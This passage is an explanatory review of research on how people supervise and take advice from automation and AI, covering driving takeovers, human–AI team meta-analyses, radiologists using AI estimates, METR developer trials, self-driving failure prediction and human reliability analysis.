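These figures are the statistical basis for the "lumberjack effect". The meta-analysis found no intermediate degree of automation that avoided it. The evidence on workload and awareness was less consistent. Four of the 11 experiments found no effect on awareness, and two, including the one in the 1999 article, found that awareness improved with more automation.

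Automation seemed to do the most harm when the machine began to select the action as well as analyse the information. Across the six experiments that included this change, tau was +0.68 for routine work and −0.90 after a breakdown. But only two of the six appear to have measured performance after a breakdown, and members of the team behind the meta-analysis had conducted both. A person who has to choose the action probably does stay more aware of the situation, but this evidence is too thin to support a figure as precise as −0.90.

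The ranking method also discards the size of each effect. It counts any difference that was not statistically significant as a tie, even in a small experiment that could easily have missed a real effect. Tau indicates the direction of the trend, so a designer cannot use it to estimate how many more failures to expect from another step of automation.

Jamieson and Skraaning, replying to Kaber, doubt that such findings can predict how people will perform in any reasonably complex system. They argue that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones and are essentially unpredictable, so researchers should build principles from evidence about complex work. According to the National Academies committee, Kaber and Endsley defend levels of automation as a systematic way to study how automation affects awareness, workload and performance. The committee concludes that intermediate levels improve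 awareness compared with full automation, but generally not enough to solve the problem.

These positions are closer than they seem. The experiments give a designer good reason to worry about automating the choice of action, but the designer still has to test the actual cockpit or control room. A power station has many automatic systems that affect each other, and its operators have years of training, whereas most of the 18 experiments tested students on a short simulation.

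### Taking back the wheel

Studies of automated driving need to measure separately how soon drivers touch the controls and how well they then respond. In one simulator experiment, the car signaled drivers to take over either five or seven seconds before they reached an obstacle. Drivers could do so within a couple of seconds in both conditions, but with five seconds' warning they braked more often and had less time to check their blind spots.

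A driver who takes two seconds to resume control has about three seconds left after the shorter warning and five after the longer one. At 60 mph, a car travels about 54 metres in those two extra seconds. Drivers used some of the extra time to decide what to do, which helped them avoid sudden braking. A study that recorded only the time to touch the wheel would have found little difference between the two warnings. Similarly, the average of 0.85 seconds that California's test drivers took to respond doesn't show whether they responded correctly.

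A driver who was doing something else has more to work out after taking over from the car. *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving* (2014), a review of driving research, found that drivers' situation awareness deteriorates when they do other tasks, both with highly automated driving and with adaptive cruise control. Adaptive cruise control manages the car's speed and distance but leaves the steering to the driver, who still has to attend to the road, while highly automated driving makes it possible to look away.

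The evidence on how much people use that opportunity is mixed. Vasta and Biondi (2025) note in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* that some studies found a marked increase in glances away from the road under partial automation, while others did not. Results also differ on whether partial automation changes drivers' mental workload. Drivers may not all behave like the operator in Tempe, who was watching a television programme, and a driver who is watching the road may not understand what is happening there.

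### A machine as a teammate

In the experiments so far, one person usually supervises one machine. Researchers at Arizona State University instead studied teams of two people and an autonomous teammate on a task involving uncrewed aircraft. A hidden person played the autonomous teammate, a method called "Wizard of Oz". The researchers introduced some failures into the automation and others into the teammate's own behaviour, then tracked trust and communication over time.

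The way team members interacted was linked to how trust developed and to how well teams recovered from both the teammate's own failures and faults elsewhere in the equipment. Trust in the teammate was related only to recovery from the teammate's own failures, so it may have little to do with solving the other faults.

These are associations, so they don't show which factor causes the other. Good communication may help a team recover, but recovering may also make it easier for a team to communicate and to trust its teammate. To separate the two effects, researchers could train some teams in how to exchange information and compare their recovery with that of untrained teams. O'Neill, McNeese and colleagues reviewed 76 empirical studies of such teams in *Human–Autonomy Teaming: A Review and Analysis of the Empirical Literature* and also call for research into the mechanisms that connect a team's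 make-up to its results.

Having a hidden person play the faulty teammate also makes the failures easier to control, because the person follows a script. But the person may reply in ways that a real system would not, which makes the failures less realistic.

### Which failures people miss

The National Academies committee adds that people are most likely to miss an event that is rare, unexpected, inconspicuous or away from where they are looking. An on-screen explanation of the machine's behaviour helps only after the person has looked at the screen. The committee therefore wants research on how to draw people's attention to situations the machine cannot handle and help them understand those situations quickly.

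To estimate where a team is likely to miss failures, an analyst could start with what else the person has to do and whether the machine gives any sign that it has failed. Experiments directly support both factors. There is also some reason for concern when the machine selects the action, but the evidence is thinner. The machine's overall reliability is a poor guide by itself. The committee cites Endsley's argument that the more reliable automation is, the less likely its supervisors are to be ready for a failure, but the gauge experiment found no difference between 56% and 87.5% reliability. Both levels are far below what anyone would accept in an airliner, so the experiment doesn't show what happens at 99.9%.

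### From the laboratory to real work

Failures are far more frequent in these experiments than in real operations. In the gauge experiment, even the more reliable of the constant-reliability systems missed a malfunction every five minutes on average, and Skitka's aid failed about every five and a half minutes. An airline pilot may go years without an unreliable airspeed reading. If a fault occurs once in 1,000 hours, observing 100 examples would take 100,000 hours, which is about a year of full-time work for 50 people.

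Researchers can get closer to real conditions by letting the machine work perfectly for a while and measuring only each person's response to its first failure. But each participant then supplies only one result, which makes estimates less precise. If 75 out of 100 people catch the failure, the 95% confidence interval for the catch rate is about 65% to 83%. Participants may also have trusted the machine for only an hour, while a car owner may have had months of uneventful driving.

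Participants also know that they are in an experiment, and researchers often warn them that the machine can fail. Both probably make them more alert than people at work, so the experiments may underestimate how often people miss real failures. But a student with a few minutes of practice and nothing at stake may miss things that an experienced operator would see. The participants were students in 14 of the 18 experiments in the 2014 meta-analysis, and experts in only three. The results did not appear to differ between novices and experts, but three experiments are too few to rule out a difference.

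For these reasons, an absolute figure such as 41% of events missed is not a reliable forecast for a cockpit or a car. The comparison between students with and without an aid is more useful, because both groups were equally inexperienced and equally aware of being tested. An organisation could repeat the comparison with its own staff and equipment by planting occasional failures in a simulator and measuring what share the staff catch.

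The machines in these experiments also made simple errors that participants could check. Skitka's students could spot a wrong instruction by glancing at gauges that were always right. Someone supervising a current AI agent that writes software or reports may have nothing so reliable to check against, and checking the result can take as long as doing the work. The older experiments therefore cannot be used to estimate how often supervisors will catch these agents' errors, though they give little reason to expect that a reminder to check will be enough.

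## What experiments on machine advice show

A person receiving a machine's advice has to judge how much weight to give it. They already know there is a decision to make, whereas a person monitoring a machine first has to notice that something is wrong. To measure how well people weigh advice, researchers compare how the person alone, the machine alone, and the person with the machine's advice perform on the same kind of case.

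A study that doesn't test the machine on its own can make a poor arrangement look good. In the earlier example of 1,000 images, such a study would have reported that errors fell from 250 to 43, but not that the machine alone would have made only 40.

### Pooled results from 106 experiments

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) searched for experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 that reported the performance of humans alone, AI alone, and the two together. They found 74 papers containing 106 experiments. Many of the experiments tested several conditions, which gave 370 comparisons in total.

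Some experiments measured accuracy, while others used error or quality scores. To combine them, Vaccaro and colleagues converted each comparison into Hedges' g, which is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, with a small correction for sample size. The standard deviation measures how widely individual results vary. If people working alone score 60 on average with a standard deviation of 10, a g of 0.5 means the team averages 65.

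| Baseline for the team | Comparisons included | g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | All | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Better member alone | All | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Better member alone | Person was better alone | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| Better member alone | Machine was better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| Better member alone | Decision tasks | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
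| Better member alone | Creation tasks | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |

If scores had a standard deviation of 10 points, the average team would score 6.4 points above the person alone (augmentation) but 2.3 points below its better member, whether person or machine (underperformance). In the experiments where the person was better than the machine, the average team outperformed both (synergy).

People chose from a fixed set of options in decision tasks and produced something open-ended, such as a text or an image, in creation tasks. Only about a tenth of the comparisons involved creation, and the gain for those is uncertain because the interval includes zero, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creation leaves more room to divide the work, because the person can supply the idea and the machine fill in the routine parts.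 In most decision tasks, the person and the machine each made the whole decision, and the person then chose between the two answers.

The results varied between experiments far more than chance would explain, so −0.23 is not a reliable forecast of how a particular team will do. The method also makes synergy slightly harder to find. It compares the team with whichever member scored higher in the experiment, and when the two are about equally good, the higher score is partly luck. A team exactly as good as both would then look slightly worse than the higher scorer. The augmentation figure may be too high, since the researchers found signs that studies with positive results were more likely to be published.

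### Hotel reviews and birds

One set of experiments in the collection kept the interface, the pool of participants and the machine's accuracy the same across several tasks, including spotting fake hotel reviews and identifying birds in photographs.

| | Hotel reviews | Birds |
|---|---|---|
| Machine alone | 73% | 73% |
| Person alone | 55% | 81% |
| Team | 69% | 90% |
| At least one member right, if their errors are unrelated | 88% | 95% |

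The first three rows are measured results. The last row is calculated from the two error rates (for hotel reviews, 1 − 0.27 × 0.45) and gives the score of someone who always knew which team member to believe. By that standard, the bird team could have scored 14 points above the person alone, and it gained 9 of them. The hotel team could have scored 15 points above the machine alone but scored 4 points below it.

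Vaccaro and colleagues think that people who are good at a task are also good at deciding when to trust their own judgement. Someone who gets 55% of reviews right, when guessing would give 50%, has very little basis for deciding whether the machine has made a mistake. That is plausible, but the bird and review tasks differ in other ways. A person can compare a photograph with the machine's answer and may see at once that it is the wrong bird, but has no such obvious way to tell that a review is fake. Testing people of different skill on the same task would help to distinguish the two explanations.

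An organisation may have good reason to keep the person even when the machine is better on average. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that a few rare errors can do more harm than many ordinary ones, for example in radiology or bail decisions. A person who prevents those errors could be worth keeping even if the team's overall accuracy falls.

### Studies since 2023

Most of the machines in these experiments were not generative AI. The losses may also have been fading. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that Vaccaro and colleagues found no overall effect when they looked only at studies from 2022 and 2023.

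*AutoAnalysis* (2026), an automated meta-analysis from the same research group that is designed to update itself, does not support that hope. It gives an augmentation effect of 0.53 (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.61) and a synergy effect of −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18). The intervals overlap with those from 2024, so the lower synergy figure does not establish that teams have become worse.

The augmentation figure in *AutoAnalysis* is based on 1,955 comparisons, but only 171 of them also measured the machine alone. The others, more than nine in ten, can't show whether a team did worse than its machine, which becomes more likely as machines improve.

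### Radiologists and a second opinion

The pooled figures reveal little about the mistakes people make with advice. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, studied these mistakes with 227 professional radiologists, who read chest X-rays from a set of 324 past patients. The radiologists saw only the X-ray for some patients, and for others they also saw the patient's clinical history, an AI system's estimate of the probability of each condition, or both. They gave their own probabilities and decided whether to recommend treatment or follow-up. Sixty-eight of them read the same patients' X-rays with and without the AI's estimates, so the researchers could see how the advice changed individual judgements.

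Most chest conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers asked five experienced chest specialists to assess every patient and used their average answer as the standard. "Accurate" here means close to that average, and the panel may have shared some of the participants' mistakes. The main results still held when the researchers defined the standard in several other ways.

The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, yet its advice did not make them more accurate on average. The advice did influence them, shrinking the average gap between their estimates and the AI's by 18%. The clinical history, which the AI did not use, brought their estimates about 4% closer to the panel's verdict. The radiologists therefore had useful information that the AI lacked, but failed to combine it with the AI's advice.

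The average effect was roughly zero because gains and losses cancelled out. Advice improved accuracy when the AI rated a condition as very unlikely, and when radiologists were unsure before seeing it. It reduced accuracy when the AI's estimate was in the uncertain middle range, and when radiologists were already confident that the condition was absent. More information should not make people less accurate on average if they combine it correctly, so the researchers looked for errors in how the radiologists updated their estimates.

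They identified two biases. The first, automation neglect, means giving the AI's evidence too little weight compared with one's own. The researchers described each radiologist's final estimate with this equation:

final log-odds = d × (log-odds from the radiologist's own reading) + b × (evidence from the AI)

The odds are the probability that the condition is present divided by the probability that it is absent, and taking their logarithm allows separate pieces of evidence to be added. For someone who combined the evidence correctly, the weights d and b would both equal 1. The radiologists' estimated weights were 0.88 for their own reading and 0.26 for the AI.

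This bias alone would waste some of the benefit, but it would not make decisions worse, because the estimate would still move in the right direction. The harm comes from the second bias, which the researchers call signal dependence neglect. The radiologists and the AI looked at the same X-rays, so the radiologists had already taken into account much of what the AI reported, but they treated all of it as new.

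Suppose that 10% of patients have a certain condition. A radiologist notices a faint shadow and estimates a 20% chance that this patient has it. The AI's estimate, based on the same shadow, is 30%. That is three times the usual rate, so it looks like new evidence for the condition, which would multiply the odds by about 3.9. A radiologist who gave it full weight would move from 20% to 49%, and one who used the weights from the experiment would move to about 30%. But if the AI's estimate was based only on the shadow, it added nothing, and the radiologist should have stayed at 20%.

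In this example, giving the AI too little weight limits the damage. Urging radiologists to trust the AI more could therefore make such cases worse, unless they also learn to allow for the overlap.

The researchers inferred the two biases from a statistical model that they had not registered in advance. Of the three models they compared, it fitted the data best and was the only one that reproduced the harm from uncertain estimates. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) also reports automation neglect, in a separate experiment that used verbal recommendations instead of probabilities.

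People can give a machine too little weight for other reasons. In an interview with Krass (2025), *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings–and How to Fix Them*, Moehring describes an experiment with fact-checkers who sometimes overrode an AI that was 95% sure a statement was true. Their main problem was overconfidence in their own information, so they needed to learn about their own limits. The radiologists also under-relied on the AI, but they were about right about their own information and needed to learn about the AI's strengths, which they underrated.

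As remedies, Moehring suggests training people to combine probabilities, or training the AI to look for what the person is likely to miss, even if that makes the AI less accurate alone. The second idea is much like the tool Strigini and colleagues imagined for breast X-rays, which would be useful because it makes errors on different cases from the human reader.

About 48% of the radiologists improved with the AI, and neither experience nor unaided accuracy reliably predicted which ones. Later work that Agarwal and colleagues cite found larger gains among people who judged their own accuracy realistically. This complicates the explanation of the bird and hotel results, since being good at a task and knowing how good you are at it may be separate abilities. Agarwal and colleagues would have either the radiologist or the AI decide alone for most patients.

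### Learning where a machine fails

Even a radiologist who knows that an AI is 85% accurate needs some idea of which cases it gets wrong to judge whether it is right about a particular patient. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) tested whether people can learn this from experience.

Online workers played a game in which objects of different shapes, sizes and colours moved along an assembly line. A machine called Marvin judged whether each object was defective. Workers who accepted Marvin's answer earned 4 cents if it was right and lost 16 cents if it was wrong. They could instead press a button to get the correct answer, which earned nothing. Workers could not tell on their own whether an object was defective, so they could only do well by learning when Marvin failed. On average, accepting made money only for objects on which Marvin was right more than 80% of the time.

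In one version, Marvin was wrong about every small circle and right about everything else. After an early loss, one worker learned to reject Marvin's advice on small red circles but went on accepting it on small blue ones. Later she rejected it on the blue ones too, but made a mistake on a red one again. It took her about 45 rounds to realise that colour did not matter, and from then on she made the best choice every time.

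Workers earned less when they had to learn two patterns, such as red squares and small circles, than when they had to learn one. They also tended to earn less when the objects had more visible features, which gave them more possible explanations to consider.

The consistency of Marvin's failures also mattered. In three versions of the game, Marvin failed on 100%, 85% or 70% of the objects that fitted the pattern and on none of the others. The share of workers making the best choice rose over the course of the game in all three. In a fourth version, Marvin failed on 85% of the objects that fitted the pattern and 15% of the others, and the share stayed near 50% throughout.

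The fourth result may exaggerate how hard random errors are to learn. Marvin was wrong on 15% of objects outside the pattern, so accepting its answer on those objects earned only 1 cent on average (0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16). A worker who understood the pattern but pressed the button every time to be safe would have lost very little. However, the results could also be too optimistic, because the researchers excluded the lowest-scoring quarter of workers to remove people who were not trying, and some of them may have tried but failed to learn. Each condition had only 25 workers before the exclusions.

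Bansal and colleagues recommend that developers choosing between two equally accurate systems pick the one whose errors are simpler and more consistent, and they would sometimes accept slightly lower accuracy for this. This is sensible for a system that advises people, but it may be of limited use. If an error pattern is simple enough for a worker to learn in 45 rounds, developers can often find and correct it too, leaving the errors that are harder to predict. An update that changes which cases the system gets wrong can also invalidate what users have learned.

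### Teaching with selected examples

The assembly-line workers discovered the pattern by losing money. In *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2022) instead tried to teach people a machine's weak points before they started work.

The method assumes that a person who meets a new case recalls similar examples and follows their lesson. If nothing similar comes to mind, the person falls back on an earlier habit. An algorithm uses this model to choose the teaching examples, adding at each step the one that would most reduce the team's errors. If people learn this way, and all the cases around each example call for the same choice, the selected set achieves at least 63% of the improvement possible with the best set of the same size.

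The researchers then tested the method on 150 online workers, who answered questions about short passages. The researchers simulated an AI that was always right on some of 11 topics and always wrong on the rest. One group of 50 workers studied nine examples that the algorithm had selected. For each example, they answered the question and then saw the correct answer and the AI's answer. They looked at two contrasting examples that marked the edge of the pattern and wrote down a rule in their own words, for example, that the AI was bad at chemistry and flowers.

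A second group studied examples chosen by LIME, an existing technique for explaining a model's output, with the important words highlighted. A third group had no teaching but, unlike the other two, could see the AI's answer during the test.

Each worker then faced 15 questions, of which the AI would get eight wrong. Workers could either answer each one themselves or press a button to submit the AI's answer. The scores below run from 0 to 100 and measure how much the words of an answer overlap with those of the correct one.

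| | Selected examples | LIME examples | No teaching, AI's answer visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 58.2 | 52.9 | 57.6 |
| Questions the workers answered themselves | 67.6 | 56.9 | 57.6 |
| Questions they left to the AI | 50.7 | 48.1 | 57.8 |
| Workers who drew the right lessons | 25 of 50 | 14 of 50 | Not applicable |

Workers who studied the selected examples did not do clearly better overall than untaught workers, since each overall score is uncertain by about 3.4 points. They were better at recognising questions they should answer themselves, but they also left more questions to the AI when it was wrong. The untaught group had the advantage of seeing the AI's answers, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of teaching. The LIME group worked under the same test conditions as the first group, and fewer of its members identified the pattern.

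Of the 50 people who studied the selected examples, the 25 who drew the right lessons scored 62.8 overall, and the other 25 scored 53.5. The lessons may not explain this difference, because the people who drew the right ones may already have been more careful readers. Even that group often failed to follow the rules they had written, and they scored only 53.4 on the questions they left to the AI.

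The simulated AI scored 46.7 alone, well below the teams. The researchers did not measure the workers alone, so the experiment can't establish augmentation or synergy. Mozannar and colleagues had first examined a leading question-answering system but found only a few small areas where its errors were concentrated, so they simulated an AI to have a clear pattern to teach. A real system may have no such pattern for users to learn.

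### Feedback and explanations

In both of these experiments, people found out during learning whether the machine had been right, but most participants in advice experiments do not. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, reviewed the 74 papers in the 2024 meta-analysis and recorded what opportunities each gave people to learn. Typically, participants judged about 30 cases in a single session, with no practice and no feedback. Only 10 of the 74 studies included conditions that gave participants the correct answer after each case.

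The negative average for synergy therefore comes mostly from studies of people who had little chance to learn when the machine was wrong. Berger and colleagues compared the two groups of studies and looked separately at those in which the machine explained its output.

| Studies | Comparisons | Synergy (g) | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| With feedback | 98 | +0.12 | −0.28 to 0.34 |
| Without feedback | 272 | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 |
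| Difference | | 0.34 | −0.01 to 0.69 |
| With explanations and feedback | 24 | +0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |
| With explanations but no feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| Difference | | 0.60 | 0.00 to 0.94 |

(The model estimates each difference separately, so it does not exactly equal the gap between the two rows above it.)

Explanations were associated with positive synergy only in studies that also gave feedback. One possible reason is that an explanation shows what information the machine relied on, but people need feedback to learn whether relying on that information works. In studies without explanations, feedback made no detectable difference.

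Only one interval in the table excludes zero, and it is for the negative effect of explanations without feedback. The data are therefore compatible with no synergy even when people receive both explanations and feedback. The positive estimate comes from 24 comparisons in at most ten studies. The paper's title calls feedback "crucial", which is a stronger claim than this evidence supports, and the text describes the reanalysis as "by no means definitive".

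None of the 74 studies randomly varied whether participants received feedback. Researchers who provide feedback may also choose clearer tasks, or tasks whose patterns people can learn, and those choices alone could produce synergy. Berger and colleagues repeated the analysis while accounting for each of the other study characteristics in the 2024 data, and the direction of the results did not change, but they could not account for differences that nobody recorded. A direct test would randomly assign participants to receive feedback, explanations, both or neither, and follow their choices from case to case.

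Evidence on how people change over time is limited. In the three studies with usable data for each case, participants learned to follow a better machine when they had informative signals, but not otherwise. Most studies report only an average over the whole session, which mixes early mistakes with any later learning. If learning takes time, those averages understate how well an experienced team would do.

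Feedback is harder to provide at work than in an experiment. Radiologists often learn the outcome only for patients whose scans looked suspicious enough to justify more tests. The team is therefore least likely to get feedback on the cases that both the radiologist and the AI wrongly cleared, which are the ones it most needs to learn from.

### Felt and measured speed

Software developers get faster feedback than radiologists because they can usually run a program and see whether it works. But they don't see how long the same task would have taken without AI. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, describes two trials that tried to measure this.

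In the first trial, which ran from February to June 2025, 16 experienced developers listed 246 tasks from open-source projects they already worked on. Each task was randomly assigned to allow or prohibit AI tools. Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), but the developers thought AI had reduced the time they needed by about 20%.

The trial did not include AI working alone, so it could measure augmentation in speed but not synergy. It also covered only 16 people, working on software they knew well with the tools of early 2025. The gap between felt and measured speed matters beyond this trial because many organisations judge AI tools by asking their users, and these developers would have recommended a tool that was slowing them down.

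METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, including agents that carry out longer pieces of work. Ten of the original developers and 47 new ones submitted more than 800 tasks.

| Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original group, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Members of that group who returned, late 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| New recruits, late 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

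Both later estimates suggest that AI saved time, but neither interval excludes a slowdown. METR considers the new data unreliable, mainly because developers had become reluctant to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without it. One developer said he avoided submitting jobs that AI could finish in 2 hours but would take him 20 hours without it.

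This kind of selection can hide a large effect. Suppose a developer has ten equally long tasks, and AI halves the time for four of them and makes no difference to the other six. AI would cut the total time by 20%. But if the developer keeps the four tasks that AI speeds up out of the trial, the trial will show no saving.

METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have made people less willing to accept tasks without AI. Some developers ran several agents at once or worked on something else while an agent was busy, which made it hard to record how long each task took. Others said the quality of their code, or the amount of testing and documentation, differed between the two conditions. METR thinks developers probably gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year before, but calls its data very weak evidence for the size of the increase. It is considering shorter, more intensive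 trials and experiments in which everyone does the same fixed tasks.

An outside reanalysis suggests that developers' expectations are still somewhat informative. In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, TFD (2026) estimated that AI sped up the submitted tasks by 6% overall, and by 12% for tasks that developers had expected it to shorten substantially. Developers made these predictions before they knew whether they could use AI, so the outcome could not have influenced them. The difference is modest and comes from the same selected tasks. If it holds up, developers may be better at telling which tasks AI will speed up than at judging how much time it saves.

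## Predicting machine and human errors from past records

The experiments on advice mostly measured the average performance of people and machines. An average is of limited use to a radiologist reading one X-ray or a driver approaching one junction, who needs to know how likely a mistake is in that case. Past cases can provide an estimate if the failures share features that are visible beforehand.

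### From past cases to a risk estimate

Suppose that 200 of the 1,000 images the machine read in the earlier example were blurred, and that 30 of its 40 errors were on those images. The machine failed on 15% of the blurred images and 1.25% of the sharp ones (10 out of 800). Its overall error rate of 4% is therefore too low an estimate for blurred images and too high for sharp ones.

A statistical model estimates the risk of failure from many features at once. Building and testing one takes several steps, each of which can go wrong. The analyst describes each past case by features known before the outcome, labels it by whether the person or machine failed, and fits the model to these cases. The analyst then tests the model on later cases that were not used to fit it.

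A feature may be known too late to be useful for prediction. Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2016), in *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection*, studied millions of chess moves and found that players made more mistakes on moves they spent longer on, perhaps because they did not know what to do. But the time spent on a move is known only after the player has moved. A related problem is that a feature may be part of the failure it is meant to predict. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) models when driver assistance disengages as a car closes on the vehicle ahead, and leaves the driver's own inputs out of the predictors. Braking would predict a takeover very well, because it is one of the ways a driver takes over.

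The labels that mark past errors can also be wrong. Verified outcomes are scarce, so analysts often use a substitute, such as a driver's intervention or a disagreement between two doctors.

Finally, a test can be too easy if it includes patients or drivers from the fitting data, because the model may have memorised them. To prevent this, Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2018), in *Direct Uncertainty Prediction for Medical Second Opinions*, kept all of each patient's eye photographs on the same side of the split, and the driver-assistance study tested its model on drivers who were not in the fitting data. Testing on later cases is stricter because they include any drift since the model was fitted.

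### Calibration

A model's predicted risks are calibrated if they match how often failures happen. For example, about 20% of the cases it rates at 20% risk should fail. To check this, analysts group the test cases by predicted risk and count the failures in each group. They need many cases, because about 12 to 28 failures among 100 cases rated at 20% would be compatible with good calibration.

A model that gave all 1,000 images the average risk of 4% would be calibrated, but it would not help anyone find the 40 errors. A useful model must also give higher risks to the cases that fail. The usual measure is the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen failure receives a higher score than a randomly chosen success. Guessing gives 50%, and perfect ranking gives 100%.

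Good ranking doesn't ensure calibration either. Halving every predicted risk changes the calibration but not the order of the cases, so the AUC stays the same. This doesn't matter for choosing the riskiest tenth of cases to check, but comparing the machine's risk with a person's requires both to be on the same scale.

### Learning from a car's disengagements

Researchers at the Technical University of Munich and BMW tried to predict when a prototype self-driving car was about to fail. Test drivers already had to take over when the car got into difficulty, so the researchers could use each disengagement as an example of a failure without extra labelling work. Kuhn, Hofbauer and colleagues first used data on the car's own state in *Introspective Black Box Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving* (2020). *Introspective Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving Using Late Fusion* (2022) added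 camera images. Kuhn's doctoral thesis, *Failure Prediction for Autonomous Systems* (2022), sets out the method in detail.

Kuhn extracted 2,549 disengagements from six months of driving in and around Munich and kept the ten seconds before each one. He added the same number of random ten-second stretches in which the system stayed on. The two sets total about 14 hours of driving.

One model receives the car's speed, steering angle, forward and sideways acceleration, and rate of turn, ten times a second. The other uses four images from the front camera, taken one second apart, and subtracts each from the next, which removes most of what hasn't changed and leaves moving cars and approaching traffic lights. Both models need three seconds of data, so in a ten-second recording the earliest prediction comes seven seconds before the disengagement.

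In this approach, called late fusion, each model estimates the probability of failure separately, and the system averages the two estimates. If the camera model gives 90% and the state model 50%, the combined estimate is 70%. Early fusion would feed all the data into a single network, but Kuhn feared that such a network would learn to rely only on the images. Late fusion also lets a safety driver see which kind of data triggered the warning.

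Averaging helps because the models make different mistakes. The state model, for example, often missed failures at unusually high speed. In the thesis, accuracy over the whole recording was 78.8% for the state model, 85.1% for the camera model and 88.2% for the two together.

The two-model system reportedly predicts failures seven seconds ahead with more than 85% accuracy and a false-positive rate of 20%, meaning that it wrongly predicts a failure in 20% of ordinary stretches.

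Kuhn counts every disengagement as a failure, whether the car or the driver triggered it, so the system also learns the drivers' caution.

The choice of ordinary driving as the comparison probably also made the task easier. The car drove considerably faster in the ordinary stretches than before disengagements, and Kuhn found signs that the state model had learned to associate low speed with disengagements. Some of the accuracy may therefore come from telling busy junctions apart from open roads, which is useful but much easier than predicting that the car will fail at a particular junction on a particular day. A harder test would compare the disengagements with uneventful trips through the same junctions.

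Results can also vary greatly from one car to another. An earlier team predicted disengagements of Tesla's Autopilot five seconds ahead with a reported accuracy of 90%. When Kuhn rebuilt their method and applied it to BMW's recordings, its accuracy was 57%, little better than chance. Their method did not learn from recorded failures, so it had less information than his, but the gap is still a good reason to test a predictor on one's own system before relying on it.

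### How many alarms would be real

Half of the recordings in the BMW data end in a failure. Failures are much rarer on the road, so an alarm from the same predictor would more often be false there.

This example uses two assumptions that don't come from the BMW study: 1% of moments on the road precede a failure, and the reported 85% is the detection rate, the share of upcoming failures that the system predicts. In 100,000 moments, the system would produce the following results:

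| | Moments | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Before a failure | 1,000 | 850 |
| Ordinary driving | 99,000 | 19,800 |
| Total | 100,000 | 20,650 |

Only 850 of the 20,650 alarms, about 4%, would be real.

The second assumption has little effect on the result. Accuracy covers both kinds of recording, so if half the test set was failures, 85% accuracy with a 20% false-positive rate implies a 90% detection rate. About 4% of alarms would still be real.

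The 1% matters much more, and it is generous. If each moment is a ten-second stretch, it means a disengagement roughly every 17 minutes, along with about 71 false alarms an hour. The California companies in Banerjee's analysis averaged one disengagement every 210 miles. At 30 mph that is one every seven hours, and only about one alarm in 600 would be real. (Those were different cars under different reporting rules, so this only indicates the scale.)

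The same correction applies to the probabilities the system produces. Suppose it gives a 90% chance of failure, or odds of 9 to 1, and that this estimate is well calibrated on data with equal numbers of failures and ordinary moments. On a road where ordinary moments outnumber failures by 99 to 1, the odds become 9 to 99, or a probability of about 8%.

A driver would soon ignore alarms like these, but the system could still be useful if an alarm triggered something less demanding than a takeover. Kuhn suggests that the car could drive more cautiously when the predicted risk is high. Slowing down unnecessarily is a nuisance, but it doesn't tire the driver.

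### What later work has improved

The car's planned path can also help predict failures. A car that has difficulty planning a way past an obstacle may change its planned path several times while still driving straight. Kuhn, Hofbauer and colleagues (2021), in *Trajectory-Based Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving*, trained a model on sequences of these plans, using more than 2,600 disengagements. Kuhn's thesis combines this model with the other two. The combined system detected over 86% of failures seven seconds ahead, with a false-positive rate below 15%.

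With the same 1% assumption, about 5% of its alarms would be real, compared with 4% before. At a detection rate of 85%, the false-positive rate would have to fall below 1% for half of the alarms to be real.

Better labels may improve predictions more than another model would. *DRARL* (2025) infers why each disengagement happened before using it to improve the car's driving. In one test, it correctly identified 568 of 600 frames from disengagements that were not failures of the car's driving decisions. Filtering out such cases would give a predictor fewer misleading examples to learn from, but the benefit would also depend on how many genuine failures were discarded, since those are the scarcest examples.

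The driver-assistance study improves the comparison instead. It covers 1,887 episodes in which a car was closing on the vehicle in front, 308 of which included a disengagement. Because every episode begins with the same kind of situation, the model can't succeed just by detecting that the car is in traffic. The model estimates the chance of a disengagement in each quarter of a second from how urgent the approach is and how quickly the urgency is growing. But the study follows each episode for at most three seconds, which is much less notice than seven.

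### Human reliability analysis

Engineers developed human reliability analysis largely for the nuclear power industry, where they have to estimate how likely an operator error is without waiting for thousands to happen. The method starts from a general error rate and adjusts it for the conditions of the task.

A widely used version is SPAR-H, which Gertman, Blackman and colleagues (2005) describe in *The SPAR-H Human Reliability Analysis Method*, a report for the US nuclear regulator. It uses a nominal error probability of 0.01 for diagnosing a problem and 0.001 for carrying out an action. The analyst multiplies this by a factor for each of eight conditions:

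error probability = nominal probability × time × stress × complexity × training × procedures × equipment × fitness for duty × working practices

A factor of 1 means that the condition is normal. Higher factors make an error more likely, and lower ones less likely.

Suppose a control-room crew has to diagnose a moderately complex fault under high stress, and everything else is normal. The stress and the complexity each double the base error probability of 0.01, so the probability of error is 0.01 × 2 × 2 = 0.04.

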